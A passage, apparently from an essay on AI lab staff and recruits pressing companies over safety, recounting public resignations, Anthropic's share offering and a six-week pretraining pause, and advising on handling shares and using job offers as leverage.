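*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that calls from AI company heads for a slowdown added to it. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI four days after Coxon's post, but he may already have been working on it. If investors were put off, it wasn't for long. Anthropic's share offering in November was the largest ever, and the company was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026).

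At the end of that month Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Coxon and Zarkesh had both left by then, but nothing shows that their departures caused it. Earlier departures don't settle whether leaving influences the company either. Sharma's resignation letter also spread widely, but later the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

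Anyone who leaves publicly should also decide beforehand what to do with any shares. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity but still had OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. The Standard reports that he now thinks only political action will slow the companies down.

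Someone who hasn't signed yet has much less to lose by putting pressure on a company. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Sukheja reports him saying that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but candidates can use the method on Anthropic too. If Martin turns down his offer because the company wouldn't let him speak in public, he should tell the hiring manager that.
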